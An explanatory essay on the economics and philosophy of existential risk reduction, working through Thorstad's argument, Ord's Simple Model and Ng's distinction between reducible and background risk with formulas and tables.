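# Does high existential risk make it less valuable to reduce that risk?

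## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Several economists and philosophers have argued that reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, can be less valuable when the risk is high. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, it will probably not last long even if it survives this one, so surviving this century adds little to its future. People who believe the risk is high should therefore often value reducing it less than people who believe it is low. This conflicts with the ordinary view that the likelier a disaster is, the more it is worth preventing. For example, a town that floods every ten years has more reason to build a flood wall than a town that floods once in a thousand.

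Survey answers fit the ordinary view. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In one, 185 Americans estimated the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years and said how high that chance would have to be before preventing extinction should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 5% and 30%, and 71% of respondents set the required chance above their own estimate. Among Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

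This evidence is weaker than it looks. Asking how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority assumes that a higher chance makes it a higher priority, which leaves respondents little room to disagree. In two experiments, Coleman and colleagues also changed the probabilities that people stated without changing their priorities. Some participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people, which lowered the median chance of extinction they required to put it first from 20% to 9.5%. A short course in weighing probabilities against stakes lowered estimates of the risk itself from 12% to 5%. Neither group differed from its control group in how it would divide resources between extinction and other problems. People seem to accept the ordinary view when a question assumes it, but it may have little to do with how they set priorities.

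### Expected value and the length of the future

The argument uses expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, which is more than one life saved for certain. By the same rule, a very small cut in the probability of extinction can be worth more than a large and certain benefit if enough is at stake. How much is at stake depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, which depends on the level of risk.

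The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes cases in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. The basic models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes after one. The philosopher David Thorstad, who has developed the argument furthest, expects in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that natural ways of relaxing this assumption would have interesting consequences but would not strengthen the case for reducing existential risk.

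The per-century risk, r, is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century, if humanity has survived until then. Suppose that r is the same in every century. Humanity then gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and through i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i. Each completed century adds one to the total, so the expected number of further centuries is the sum of these probabilities:

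(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

We can check the right-hand side by calling the sum T. Multiplying T by (1 − r) removes only its first term, which is 1 − r. So T − (1 − r)T = 1 − r, and therefore rT = 1 − r. The present century counts as the first of the further centuries if humanity reaches the end of it.

At a risk of 20%, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which comes to 4. At 0.1% it comes to 999. *High risk, low reward* expresses these results in units of v, the value of one century of human existence at its present level. If every century is worth v, the expected future is worth 4v in the riskier world and 999v in the safer one. When the risk is 200 times as high, the expected future is about 1/250 as long. The table adds other levels of risk and gives the chance of lasting at least ten centuries at each (own arithmetic).

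| Per-century risk | Expected further centuries | Chance of lasting ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3% |
| 20% | 4 | 11% |
| One in six | 5 | 16% |
| 5% | 19 | 60% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99% |

Two of these rows match the American medians in the survey, which were 5% for the estimated risk of extinction and 30% for the risk at which preventing it should become the top priority. If the risk were the same in every century, the expected future would be nineteen centuries at 5% and a little over two at 30%. However, respondents were asked only about the next hundred years.

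### Why extinction seems so much worse than other disasters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard argument for treating extinction as a special case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). After the first war the survivors could rebuild, though it might take centuries. The second war kills only another 1% of the people now alive, but it also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing.

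Parfit's guess about most people seems to have been right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of the comparison to members of the British public, with 80% dead instead of 99%. Of the 213 people who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, only 23% thought the difference between 80% dead and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead. The share was 50% among other participants who first read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and 77% among those who read that this future would be both very long and better than today in every way. An American sample showed the same pattern, with somewhat lower percentages.

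So people find extinction worse the more they think about the future it would destroy and the better they expect that future to be. Parfit's comparison also depends on that future, which is shorter when the risk per century is high. Suppose the survivors of the lesser war rebuild quickly and then face a constant extinction risk of 20% per century. They can expect four more centuries. If the risk were 0.1%, they could expect 999, so extinction would destroy a future about 250 times as long (own arithmetic). Even if Parfit is right that extinction is far worse than near-extinction, how much worse depends heavily on the risk that comes afterwards.

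### The astronomical value thesis and existential risk pessimism

Some of Parfit's followers have concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than work on poverty, global health or racial injustice. Thorstad formulates their position as the astronomical value thesis, which holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. By "astronomical" he means extremely large, but he sets no number. The thesis could be false even if humanity's future could be enormously valuable, because even the best available action might secure only a small part of that future.

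Schubert and colleagues report Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could contain 10^16 human lives of normal length. At ten billion lives per century, they would fill a million centuries. For humanity to expect to survive that much longer under a constant risk, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century (own arithmetic). Bostrom's figure describes how many lives are possible, and only someone very optimistic about survival would expect that many.

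Many people who think that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important are pessimistic about survival. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, and Thorstad uses 20% as his example. He cites several well-known estimates of about that size or higher. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with engineered pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence among the main sources. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilization had a 50% chance of collapsing by the same date, though people might recover from a collapse. Coleman and colleagues mention a lower estimate, a median of 6% for this century, from a later survey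 of 80 specialists in extinction risk.

These estimates all cover only this century, but the expected number of further centuries depends mostly on the risk in later ones. Getting from Ord's one in six to an expected future of five centuries requires assuming that the risk stays at one in six indefinitely, an assumption that is easy to make without noticing. *High risk, low reward* treats pessimism as a view about risk "this century", but *Guest Post*, Thorstad's short blog summary of the article, defines it as the claim that "per-century levels of existential risk are very high". Only pessimism in the second sense implies a short future. Many pessimists, including Ord, instead accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level if humanity survives.

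Critics of the astronomical value thesis have mostly attacked its ethical or decision-theoretic assumptions. They doubt, for example, that it is good to bring additional happy people into existence, or that people should let a tiny probability of a vast gain decide what they do. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* grants such assumptions for the sake of argument. Its models are compatible with ordinary expected utility theory and with totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. A defender of the thesis therefore cannot reply that Thorstad undervalues future people. The disagreement is over the empirical questions of how high the risk is, how long it will stay there, and how much anyone can do about it.

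The conclusion is a paradox in the sense that it is surprising, but it involves no contradiction. Higher risk means there is more danger to remove this century, but if the risk persists, there is also less future to protect. In the simplest model, these two effects cancel exactly for an action that cuts this century's risk by a given fraction. Under other assumptions, either effect can be larger. Thorstad allows that prevention may be quite valuable at the current margin. He denies only that pessimism about risk helps to show that prevention has astronomical value.

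### Origins of the argument

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng was writing about decisions that affect humanity's chances of survival as early as 1991, as Ng (2018) recalls in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*. Most of the later discussion builds on a simple model that Ord (2014) presented in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. On this model that value is "large, but not overwhelming", and Ord used it to find the assumptions that would make the value truly vast. Ng (2016) published a related result in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, showing that a rise in the probability of extinction "may increase or decrease our willingness to reduce" it and stating the conditions for each. Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, built a simple model of the long-term future from a totalist and consequentialist standpoint; a version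 of the paper is under the name Thomas M. Sittler. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, credited the model to Ord and Adamczewski and extended it to argue that pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the revised version in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*.

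## Why constant risk limits the value of making one century safer

The Simple Model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same existential risk, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Adamczewski derives the model from a more general formula, in which the value of each future century is the probability that humanity survives through it, times the expected number of beings who matter morally, times the average value of their lives. The Simple Model fixes population times quality of life at v, so only the probability of survival changes from one century to the next.

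The expected value of the world today, V[W], is therefore v times the expected number of further centuries:

V[W] = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

We can reach the same result by another route, which also shows where the value of prevention comes from. Let S be the value of surviving: the expected value of this century and all later ones, if humanity gets through this century. In that case this century's v is secure. Humanity then enters the next century facing the same risk as before, gets through it with probability 1 − r, and is again in a position worth S. So:

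S = v + (1 − r)S

rS = v

S = v/r

Humanity will survive the present century with probability 1 − r, and surviving it is worth v/r, so the value of the world today, V[W], is (1 − r) × v/r, as before. At a risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth 5v and the world today is worth 4v. At 2%, the figures are 50v and 49v.

### Cutting this century's risk by a fraction

Suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f of itself, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting the risk in any later century. The value of surviving stays at v/r, because it depends only on later risk. Only the chance of surviving changes:

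Value without the action: (1 − r) × v/r

Value with the action: (1 − r + fr) × v/r

Difference: fr × v/r = fv

The answer does not depend on the level of risk. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with two cases. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it for this century alone raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 90%. Surviving is worth 5v, so the value of the world rises from 4v to 4.5v. If the risk is 2% per century, the same halving raises the chance from 98% to 99%. Surviving is worth 50v, so the value of the world rises from 49v to 49.5v. The gain in both cases is 0.5v, the value of half a century.

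The value of prevention is the probability of catastrophe that the action removes, fr, multiplied by the value of surviving, v/r. Pessimism raises the probability removed and lowers the value of surviving. The table shows both factors for a 10% relative reduction in risk (own arithmetic).

| Per-century risk | Probability removed (fr) | Value of surviving (v/r) | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
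| 50% | 5 points | 2v | 0.1v |
| 20% | 2 points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 1,000v | 0.1v |

Adamczewski quotes Ord as saying that there is "no sweet spot", meaning no middle level of risk where prevention is most valuable because the risk is high enough to matter and low enough to leave a long future. As the risk rises, the expected length of the future falls by the same factor.

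The product holds in many more cases than the cancellation does. In the discussion under his online summary of the paper, Thorstad reported an observation by the mathematician David Holmes that every one of Thorstad's models of an action affecting only this century gives the action a value of V[W] × fr/(1 − r). Thorstad had not checked the proof, but it is short. If an action changes only the chance of getting through this century, then V[W] = (1 − r)S whatever happens later, so S = V[W]/(1 − r). Putting this into fr × S gives Holmes's formula (own arithmetic). At a risk of 20%, a 10% relative reduction is therefore always worth one fortieth of the value of the world, and it can be worth more only if the future is more valuable.

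The cancellation requires the stronger assumption that later centuries carry the same risk as this one. Adamczewski initially writes this century's risk as r₁ and the risk in later centuries as r, which makes the value of a relative reduction fr₁ × v/r. Pessimism about this century alone raises that value, while pessimism about later centuries lowers it, so the two effects cancel only for someone equally pessimistic about both.

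### Why one safe century is worth only one century

If f is 100%, the action removes all of this century's risk and is worth exactly v, the most that any action confined to this century can be worth. People are then sure to complete the century, and they start the next one in the same position they are in today, with a future worth V[W]. The action therefore raises the value of the world from V[W] to v + V[W]. Getting through the century is worth much more than v (5v at a risk of 20% and 1,000v at 0.1%), but the action adds only v because humanity already had a good chance of getting through and the danger afterwards stays the same.

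A game of dice works the same way (own example). A player earns £1 for each roll of a die that isn't a one, and the game ends when they roll a one. The expected winnings are £5 with an ordinary die and £99 with a hundred-sided die. If the player can skip one roll and still collect the pound, their expected winnings rise by exactly £1 in either game, because they then face the same game as before. The skip has a one in six chance of preventing a loss of £6 with the ordinary die (the pound for that roll plus the £5 expected from later rolls), and a one in a hundred chance of preventing a loss of £100 with the hundred-sided die.

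Constant risk also keeps most of the expected future close to the present. By Adamczewski's formula, half of the expected duration falls within the first 69 centuries if the risk is 1% per century. At 20%, half falls within about the first three (own arithmetic). A future of millions of centuries remains possible in both cases, but is so unlikely that it adds almost nothing to the expected value.

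A century of human existence is still worth a great deal. If ten billion people live in a century, halving this century's risk is worth five billion lives in expectation (own arithmetic). Ord accepts that adding half a century in expectation may be very valuable, but as Adamczewski reports, he also thinks the benefit is proportionate to the difficulty of achieving it. To halve the risk, people might have to give up new technologies or live with much stricter security and surveillance. Smaller reductions are worth proportionally less. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of cutting this century's risk by one trillionth, which is worth a trillionth of a century. With ten billion people, that is one hundredth of a life (own arithmetic), and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

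Informal arguments for the overwhelming importance of survival often use a different calculation, which Ord called the trivial model. It multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential, A, by the probability of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If R is the total risk over all time, the future is worth (1 − R)A. If A equals the value of a million centuries, cutting R by one percentage point is worth 10,000v. On the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, which is 200,000 times less (own arithmetic).

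Adamczewski makes two complaints about the trivial model. First, it assigns no value to partial success, although surviving for a thousand centuries and then dying out is clearly better than dying out now. Second, it makes it easy to confuse R with this century's risk. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point reduces R by one point only if there is no danger later. Under a constant risk, R is 100% because a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and removing this century's risk only postpones it. The trivial model is a reasonable approximation for someone who expects humanity to be almost completely safe once it has survived this century, but the argument then depends almost entirely on that expectation, which the formula doesn't state.

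### What Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad each contributed

The exact cancellation and the reason for measuring reductions as fractions both come from Ord. Thorstad's online summary gave Adamczewski joint credit for the model, but Adamczewski objected in the comments that it was "definitely the work of Ord". He had written his own paper as an undergraduate in 2017, working from an unpublished draft of Ord's. He said he had added a more explicit exposition, a longer discussion and some extensions, which he no longer thought worth putting into mathematics. Ord later published a condensed version of the model as an appendix to *The Precipice*, and Adamczewski worried that readers of the published versions would give Ord too little credit. Thorstad replied that he had learned more from the two papers together than he would have from either alone.

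Thorstad added models in which the value of a century grows faster than Ord and Adamczewski had assumed, and criticized several arguments that risk will soon fall. Vanderbilt University, where he works, announced the article under the headline *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). The Simple Model alone does not support that headline, because under that model optimists and pessimists should agree on the value of an action that cuts the risk by a given fraction.

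### Cutting the risk by percentage points

Comparing equal fractions may seem unfair. Taking the risk from 20% to 10% could be much harder than taking it from 2% to 1%, though both cut it in half. *High risk, low reward* raises this objection and considers absolute reductions instead, such as from 20% to 19% and from 2% to 1%. If an action lowers this century's risk from r to r − d, its value is:

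(1 − r + d) × v/r − (1 − r) × v/r = dv/r

The value of a reduction now depends on the level of risk. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. The objection therefore weakens the pessimist's case, because the pessimist now values the same reduction less than the optimist does. Thorstad compares risks of 20% and 0.2% and finds that the same absolute reduction is worth a hundred times as much at the lower level.

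However, the reduction d cannot exceed the risk r. If the risk is 0.2%, the largest possible reduction is 0.2 percentage points, which is worth v. At a risk of 20%, the same reduction is worth only 0.01v, but removing all 20 points is also worth v (own arithmetic). The most that anyone can gain from making this century safer is therefore the same at both levels of risk.

Adamczewski's paper overlooks this limit in one place. It says that halving a 1% risk would add fifty centuries to the expected future. That figure comes from subtracting fifty percentage points from a risk of one point. Halving the risk removes half a point and adds half a century, as the paper's own formula for relative reductions shows. The paper then calls half a century "dramatically lower" than the earlier estimate and attributes the difference to diminishing returns, but in this example the difference comes entirely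 from the mistake.

The formulas for relative and absolute reductions always give the same value for a single action. Cutting risk from 20% to 18% is a 10% relative reduction and a two-point absolute reduction, and it is worth 0.1v under either formula. The formulas differ only when we compare actions at different levels of risk, because then we have to decide which actions count as equivalent.

### How the cost of reducing risk depends on its level

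People usually want to compare what the same effort, such as a billion dollars or a thousand careers, would achieve if the risk were high and if it were low. That depends on tractability, the amount by which a given effort reduces the risk. The Simple Model contains no assumption about tractability, so we add one when we choose to compare either relative or absolute reductions. Comparing equal relative reductions assumes that the same effort removes ten times as many percentage points from a risk ten times as high, while comparing equal absolute reductions assumes that it removes the same number from both.

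A project's value can depend greatly on whether it cuts risk by a fixed proportion or by a fixed amount. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) assumes a 1% extinction risk this century and a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts that risk by a hundredth, to 0.99%. He takes the project estimate from Millett and Snyder-Beattie and uses it only to calculate the benefit to people alive today. On the Simple Model, the project is worth 0.01v. If the risk were 20% and the project still cut it by a hundredth, to 19.8%, it would still be worth 0.01v. If the project still removed only 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth 0.0005v, a twentieth as much (own arithmetic). We can't tell from Lewis's estimate which to expect, since it covers only one level of risk.

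Ord prefers fractions because removing a percentage point of risk should become much harder when very few remain. If the risk is only 1%, a project would have to eliminate every danger to remove one point, which is harder than removing one point from a risk of 20%. This is a good reason to reject equal absolute reductions at low levels of risk, but it does not show that the difficulty changes at exactly the rate that makes the two factors cancel.

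Another natural assumption is that equal effort changes the log-odds of catastrophe by an equal amount. The odds of catastrophe are r/(1 − r), so a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A commenter on Thorstad's summary suggested that log-odds might be a better scale for existential risk than percentage points, though they were discussing how risk changes over time. Such scales suit probabilities because they treat certainty and impossibility alike. A little more effort is most likely to decide the outcome when the risk is near 50%, and will rarely do so when catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible.

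We can work out the value of a small change in the log-odds, δ, from the two-factor product (own arithmetic). The log-odds are ln r − ln(1 − r). Their rate of change with respect to r is 1/r + 1/(1 − r), which equals 1/[r(1 − r)]. Lowering the log-odds by δ therefore lowers the risk by about r(1 − r)δ. Multiplying by the value of surviving gives:

r(1 − r)δ × v/r = (1 − r)δv

Pessimism now lowers the value of prevention, but only slightly. The table compares the three assumptions at different levels of risk (own arithmetic).

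| Per-century risk | Cut of 1% of the risk | Cut of 0.1 percentage points | Log-odds lowered by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01v | 0.002v | 0.005v |
| 20% | 0.01v | 0.005v | 0.008v |
| 2% | 0.01v | 0.05v | about 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 0.01v | 1v | about 0.01v |

When the risk rises from 0.1% to 20%, the value of equal effort stays the same, falls by a fifth or falls by a factor of 200, depending on the assumption. The factor of 200 is the least credible, because an effort that would barely affect a 20% risk would have to eliminate a 0.1% risk completely. The pattern is much the same for larger changes in the odds. Halving the odds is worth 0.49v at a 2% risk and 0.44v at a 20% risk, which it reduces to about 11%.

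### Whether high risks are cheaper to reduce

None of these three assumptions makes prevention more valuable to the pessimist, but a fourth could. A high risk may include dangers that people could easily remove but have so far ignored, while a low risk may be what is left after they have dealt with the easy problems. The same effort might then cut a high risk by a larger fraction. Suppose a budget would halve the risk if it were 20%, but would cut it by only a hundredth of its size if it were 2%. The budget is then worth 0.5v to the pessimist and 0.01v to the optimist (own arithmetic). This assumption is consistent with the Simple Model, and it would make the ordinary view correct that likelier disasters are more worth preventing.

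However, this reply works only if the number of percentage points that a given effort removes grows faster than the risk itself. An effort that takes 0.02 points off a 2% risk would have to take more than 0.2 points off a 20% risk before the pessimist had more reason to make it, because 0.2 points is the same fraction of the higher risk. Even if reductions are cheap, making this century safe is worth at most v on this model, so prevention could be an excellent use of money but could not have astronomical value.

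Neglect alone does not meet the condition, because optimists and pessimists can see the same budgets and laboratories. If the world spends too little on safety, cheap reductions may be available whoever is right about the risk. How much a pessimist should expect safety work to achieve depends on why they think the risk is high. Someone who fears engineered pandemics because laboratories are careless may expect simple rules to prevent a large share of them, while someone who fears them because no defence would work in time should expect the same effort to achieve less (own example). The models give no reason to expect either kind of pessimist to be more common.

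Another commenter under Thorstad's summary argued that reducing risk may be much easier than the models suggest, because engineers routinely make failures many times less likely, and in computing each additional unit of resources can roughly halve the chance of an error. Thorstad agreed that explicit models of how resources produce safety would be very useful. But if each unit of effort halves the risk, equal effort removes equal fractions, which is the assumption under which pessimism makes no difference. Each further halving within one century is also worth less. If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk to 10% is worth 0.5v, cutting it again to 5% adds 0.25v, and cutting it to 2.5% adds 0.125v (own arithmetic). The total approaches v but never exceeds it. The commenter's argument is stronger against the assumption that later generations, with far greater resources,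 would leave the risk at 20%.

So far, each action has applied to the total risk, but many real projects address a single danger. Ord puts the total risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in ten thousand per century. A project that removed all of it for this century would lower the probability of extinction by about the same amount whether the risk from other dangers was 20% or 0.1% per century. The project would be worth about 0.0005v in the first case and 0.09v in the second (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks the other dangers are large therefore has much less reason to fund it, regardless of how the cost of reducing those dangers depends on their level.

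## Risk we can reduce and risk we cannot: Ng's result

Ng uses the term "exogenous risks" for natural dangers, such as asteroids, whose causes are largely beyond human control. He distinguishes them from anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war and catastrophic climate change, which come from human activity. A higher exogenous risk makes future benefits less likely, so people should sacrifice less for them now. But a higher anthropogenic risk may justify a larger sacrifice, because people could remove more risk.

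Ng illustrates this with a house threatened by bushfire. As a fire becomes more likely, the owner will want to spend less on interior decoration, which does nothing to prevent it, but will be more willing to clear the ground outside or use less flammable materials. In a footnote, however, Ng adds that greater danger also makes the owner less certain of enjoying the house in later years, so clearing the ground could become either more or less valuable. *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* examines the same intuition and sets out precise conditions for each outcome.

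Suppose a house gives its owner £10,000 worth of use a year, has the same chance of burning down every year, and can't be rebuilt (own example, ignoring interest). The owner can expect 99 more years of use if the annual chance of fire is 1%, and nine if it is 10%. Decoration that adds £500 of enjoyment a year is therefore worth £49,500 at the lower risk and £4,500 at the higher one. Clearing the ground around the house for one year, which halves that year's chance of fire, is worth £5,000 at either risk. The higher risk makes decorating less valuable but doesn't change the value of clearing the ground, as in the Simple Model.

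Now suppose a landslide also has a 5% chance of destroying the house each year. The same clearance is then worth about £800 if the chance of fire is 1% and about £3,300 if it is 10%. A greater danger of fire now makes the clearance more valuable, as most people would expect. Real houses are more like this one, because flooding, wear or demolition for a new road can also end their useful lives. The intuition about fire clearance may therefore depend on these other risks.

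### A calculation with two existential risks

The same calculation works for humanity (own arithmetic). Let a be the risk per century that people can reduce and e the background risk that they cannot. Both recur every century, independently of each other. Humanity gets through a century only if it avoids both catastrophes, so the total risk is:

r = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − e)

Suppose that someone removes a fraction f of the reducible risk this century. The chance of avoiding that catastrophe rises by fa, but this helps only if humanity also avoids the background catastrophe, which has probability 1 − e. Surviving is worth v/r, so the action is worth:

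fa(1 − e)v/r

The table gives this value for several combinations of risk, along with the value of removing one percentage point of the reducible risk.

| Reducible risk (a) | Background risk (e) | Total risk (r) | Removing a fraction f of a | Removing one point of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | fv | 0.1v |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | fv | 0.05v |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 0.47fv | 0.047v |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 0.64fv | 0.032v |
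| 10% | 20% | 28% | 0.29fv | 0.029v |

If both risks start at 10%, doubling the reducible risk makes a given fractional cut in it worth about a third more, while doubling the background risk makes the same cut worth about two fifths less. The total risk is 28% in both cases, yet the cut is worth more than twice as much when the larger risk is the reducible one. Pessimism can therefore raise or lower the value of prevention, depending on which risk someone is pessimistic about.

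Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by a(1 − e) gives the value as fv/(1 + E/a), where E is the odds of a background catastrophe, e/(1 − e). The value rises when a grows by a larger proportion than E and falls when a grows by a smaller proportion. This exact condition comes from the Simple Model. Ng compares the total welfare at stake with the marginal welfare people give up, so his conditions need not take this form.

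Pessimism about the reducible risk can recover only some of the value lost to background risk, so it can never raise the value above fv, the value of the same cut without background risk. The increase also depends on the action removing more percentage points when the risk is higher. If the action always removes one percentage point, more risk of either kind makes it less valuable, as the last column shows. This is why Ng refers to the scope for reducing a risk and not just its size.

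The line between natural and human-caused dangers is only a rough guide to what people can reduce. An asteroid is natural, but a spacecraft might deflect it. Ng would continue to monitor and study such dangers but leave them largely to later generations, because the dangers are rare and later generations will have better means. He cites an estimate that asteroids large enough to cause global damage, though not to threaten survival, hit the Earth about once every 120,000 years. Nuclear war is human-caused, but someone working only on pandemics can do nothing about it. The background risk is therefore larger for a charity that works on one danger than for a government that can act against several.

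### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Ng presents his distinction as a correction to the way economists discount the future. They usually discount future income and consumption by 3% to 5% a year, partly because money invested today grows and partly because people will probably be richer. Ng accepts this for consumption but argues that we should discount future welfare only for the chance that it never arrives. He calls this annual rate the uncertainty discount rate.

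Ignoring everything after the first 200 years makes very little difference if the question is about consumption, but it leaves out almost all the value if the question is about survival. By Ng's calculation, an income of $10,000 a year that starts in 200 years and continues forever is worth only $11.56 today at a discount rate of 5%. If we instead discount a constant stream of welfare at 0.01% a year, about 98% of its value comes after the first 200 years (own arithmetic).

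Discounting captures the whole effect of an exogenous risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, models the risks that advanced AI poses to an economy and treats other dangers, such as pandemics and asteroids, as background. If these other dangers have a constant annual probability, they can be included in the model by adding that probability to the discount rate. But a measure that reduces extinction risk lowers the discount rate, and Ng complains that most analyses take the rate as given.

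Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, which sounds like the pessimist's problem. In their model, people risk dying individually and risk everyone dying at once. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts the future equally for both risks. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves discounts only for extinction if the population is constant, because new generations replace people who die individually, but no one is left to replace them after extinction. Acknowledging a higher extinction risk therefore makes even altruistic people less patient, and Growiec and Prettner expect them to invest less in preventing extinction.

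This last step does not follow from the model, in which extinction risk is fixed and nobody can pay to lower it. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk. But investment in prevention is meant to lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. In Ng's example, their model explains why people threatened by fire stop decorating, but we can learn little from it about whether they will clear the ground.

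The argument is stronger when prevention takes a long time to work. On the Simple Model, an action that cuts next century's risk by a fraction f is worth (1 − r)fv today, because humanity has to survive this century first. That is 0.98fv if the risk is 2% per century and 0.8fv if it is 20% (own arithmetic).

### Why Ng still finds prevention compelling

Ng puts the uncertainty discount rate below 0.01% a year. If the rate is constant, humanity's expected future is more than 10,000 years, the risk per century is below 1%, and surviving this century is worth more than 100v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and an expected future of about 1,000 years.

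Ng also argues that reducing extinction risk requires people to give up little welfare. Happiness research suggests that most people are fairly happy, and that extra consumption adds little to their happiness once they are modestly comfortable. Giving up some consumption would therefore reduce welfare only slightly compared with extinction. Ng concludes that, under a wide range of assumptions, the benefits of reducing extinction risk are many thousand times the welfare given up.

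A rough calculation shows how much this conclusion depends on the low discount rate (own arithmetic, with invented figures). Suppose a measure uses 1% of the world's consumption for a year, which lowers that year's welfare by 0.1%, and reduces the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At Ng's rate, survival is worth 10,000 years of welfare, so the measure gains ten years of welfare and loses a thousandth of a year, which makes the gain 10,000 times the loss. If the risk were 20% in every century, survival would be worth only 500 years of welfare, and the gain would be 500 times the loss. The measure would be a twentieth as valuable but still well worth taking.

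Ng also compares two rates of economic growth. If income per person grows at 1.5% a year, people 300 years from now will be 87 times as rich as we are. If strong environmental protection lowers growth to 1.4%, they will be nearly 65 times as rich. He thinks we should clearly choose the protection, because under faster growth those people may never be born. The example shows that the cost is bearable, but it doesn't show how much extinction risk the protection would remove.

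*Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious on measures that may involve our destruction* (Ng 1993) considers whether humanity's expected welfare might be infinite. If it were, even a tiny improvement in the chance of survival would be worth an enormous sacrifice. Ng argued that limits on population and average welfare make expected welfare finite, so costs can still matter, though advances such as genetic engineering could make expected welfare vastly larger.

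Ng's estimate of the discount rate is the weakest part of the argument. He discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations. Some people infer that civilizations usually destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage, which would imply a high discount rate. Ng replies that the galaxy is so large that most civilizations would not have had time to reach us. But he adds that the rate can stay low "if we are responsible in the next century or two", and especially once people live beyond Earth. His low rate therefore assumes some success in reducing risk, so someone who expects later generations to fail cannot use it to judge what prevention is worth.

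### Thorstad's correction for background risk

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023; a version appeared in *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*) applies the distinction between reducible and background risk to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work Lewis also used. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They assumed that each catastrophe would destroy 10^16 years of human life, the total if ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next million years. To find the expected number of life-years saved, they multiplied the number of catastrophes expected in a century by the 1% reduction and by the life-years lost in each. Dividing the cost by this number gave about 13 cents to $1,600 per life-year, depending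 on how they estimated the number of catastrophes.

The figure of 10^16 is correct only if nothing else ends humanity during those million years. Thorstad replaces it with the number of life-years that humanity can expect if the total risk per century is a constant r, which includes a biological risk b. A century of ten billion people contains 10^12 life-years, so cutting biological risk by 1% in this century alone adds 10^12 × 0.01b/r life-years. In units of v, that is 0.01 × b/r. (The formula lacks the factor 1 − e because Thorstad assumes that two catastrophes never happen in the same century.) The value of the project therefore depends on the share of the total risk that comes from biology, so it stays the same if every risk doubles but falls if only the other risks grow.

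Thorstad also considers an intervention that cuts biological risk by 1% in every century. The table gives the cost per life-year in each case.

| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | Cut in every century, r = 20% | Cut this century only, r = 20% | Cut this century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
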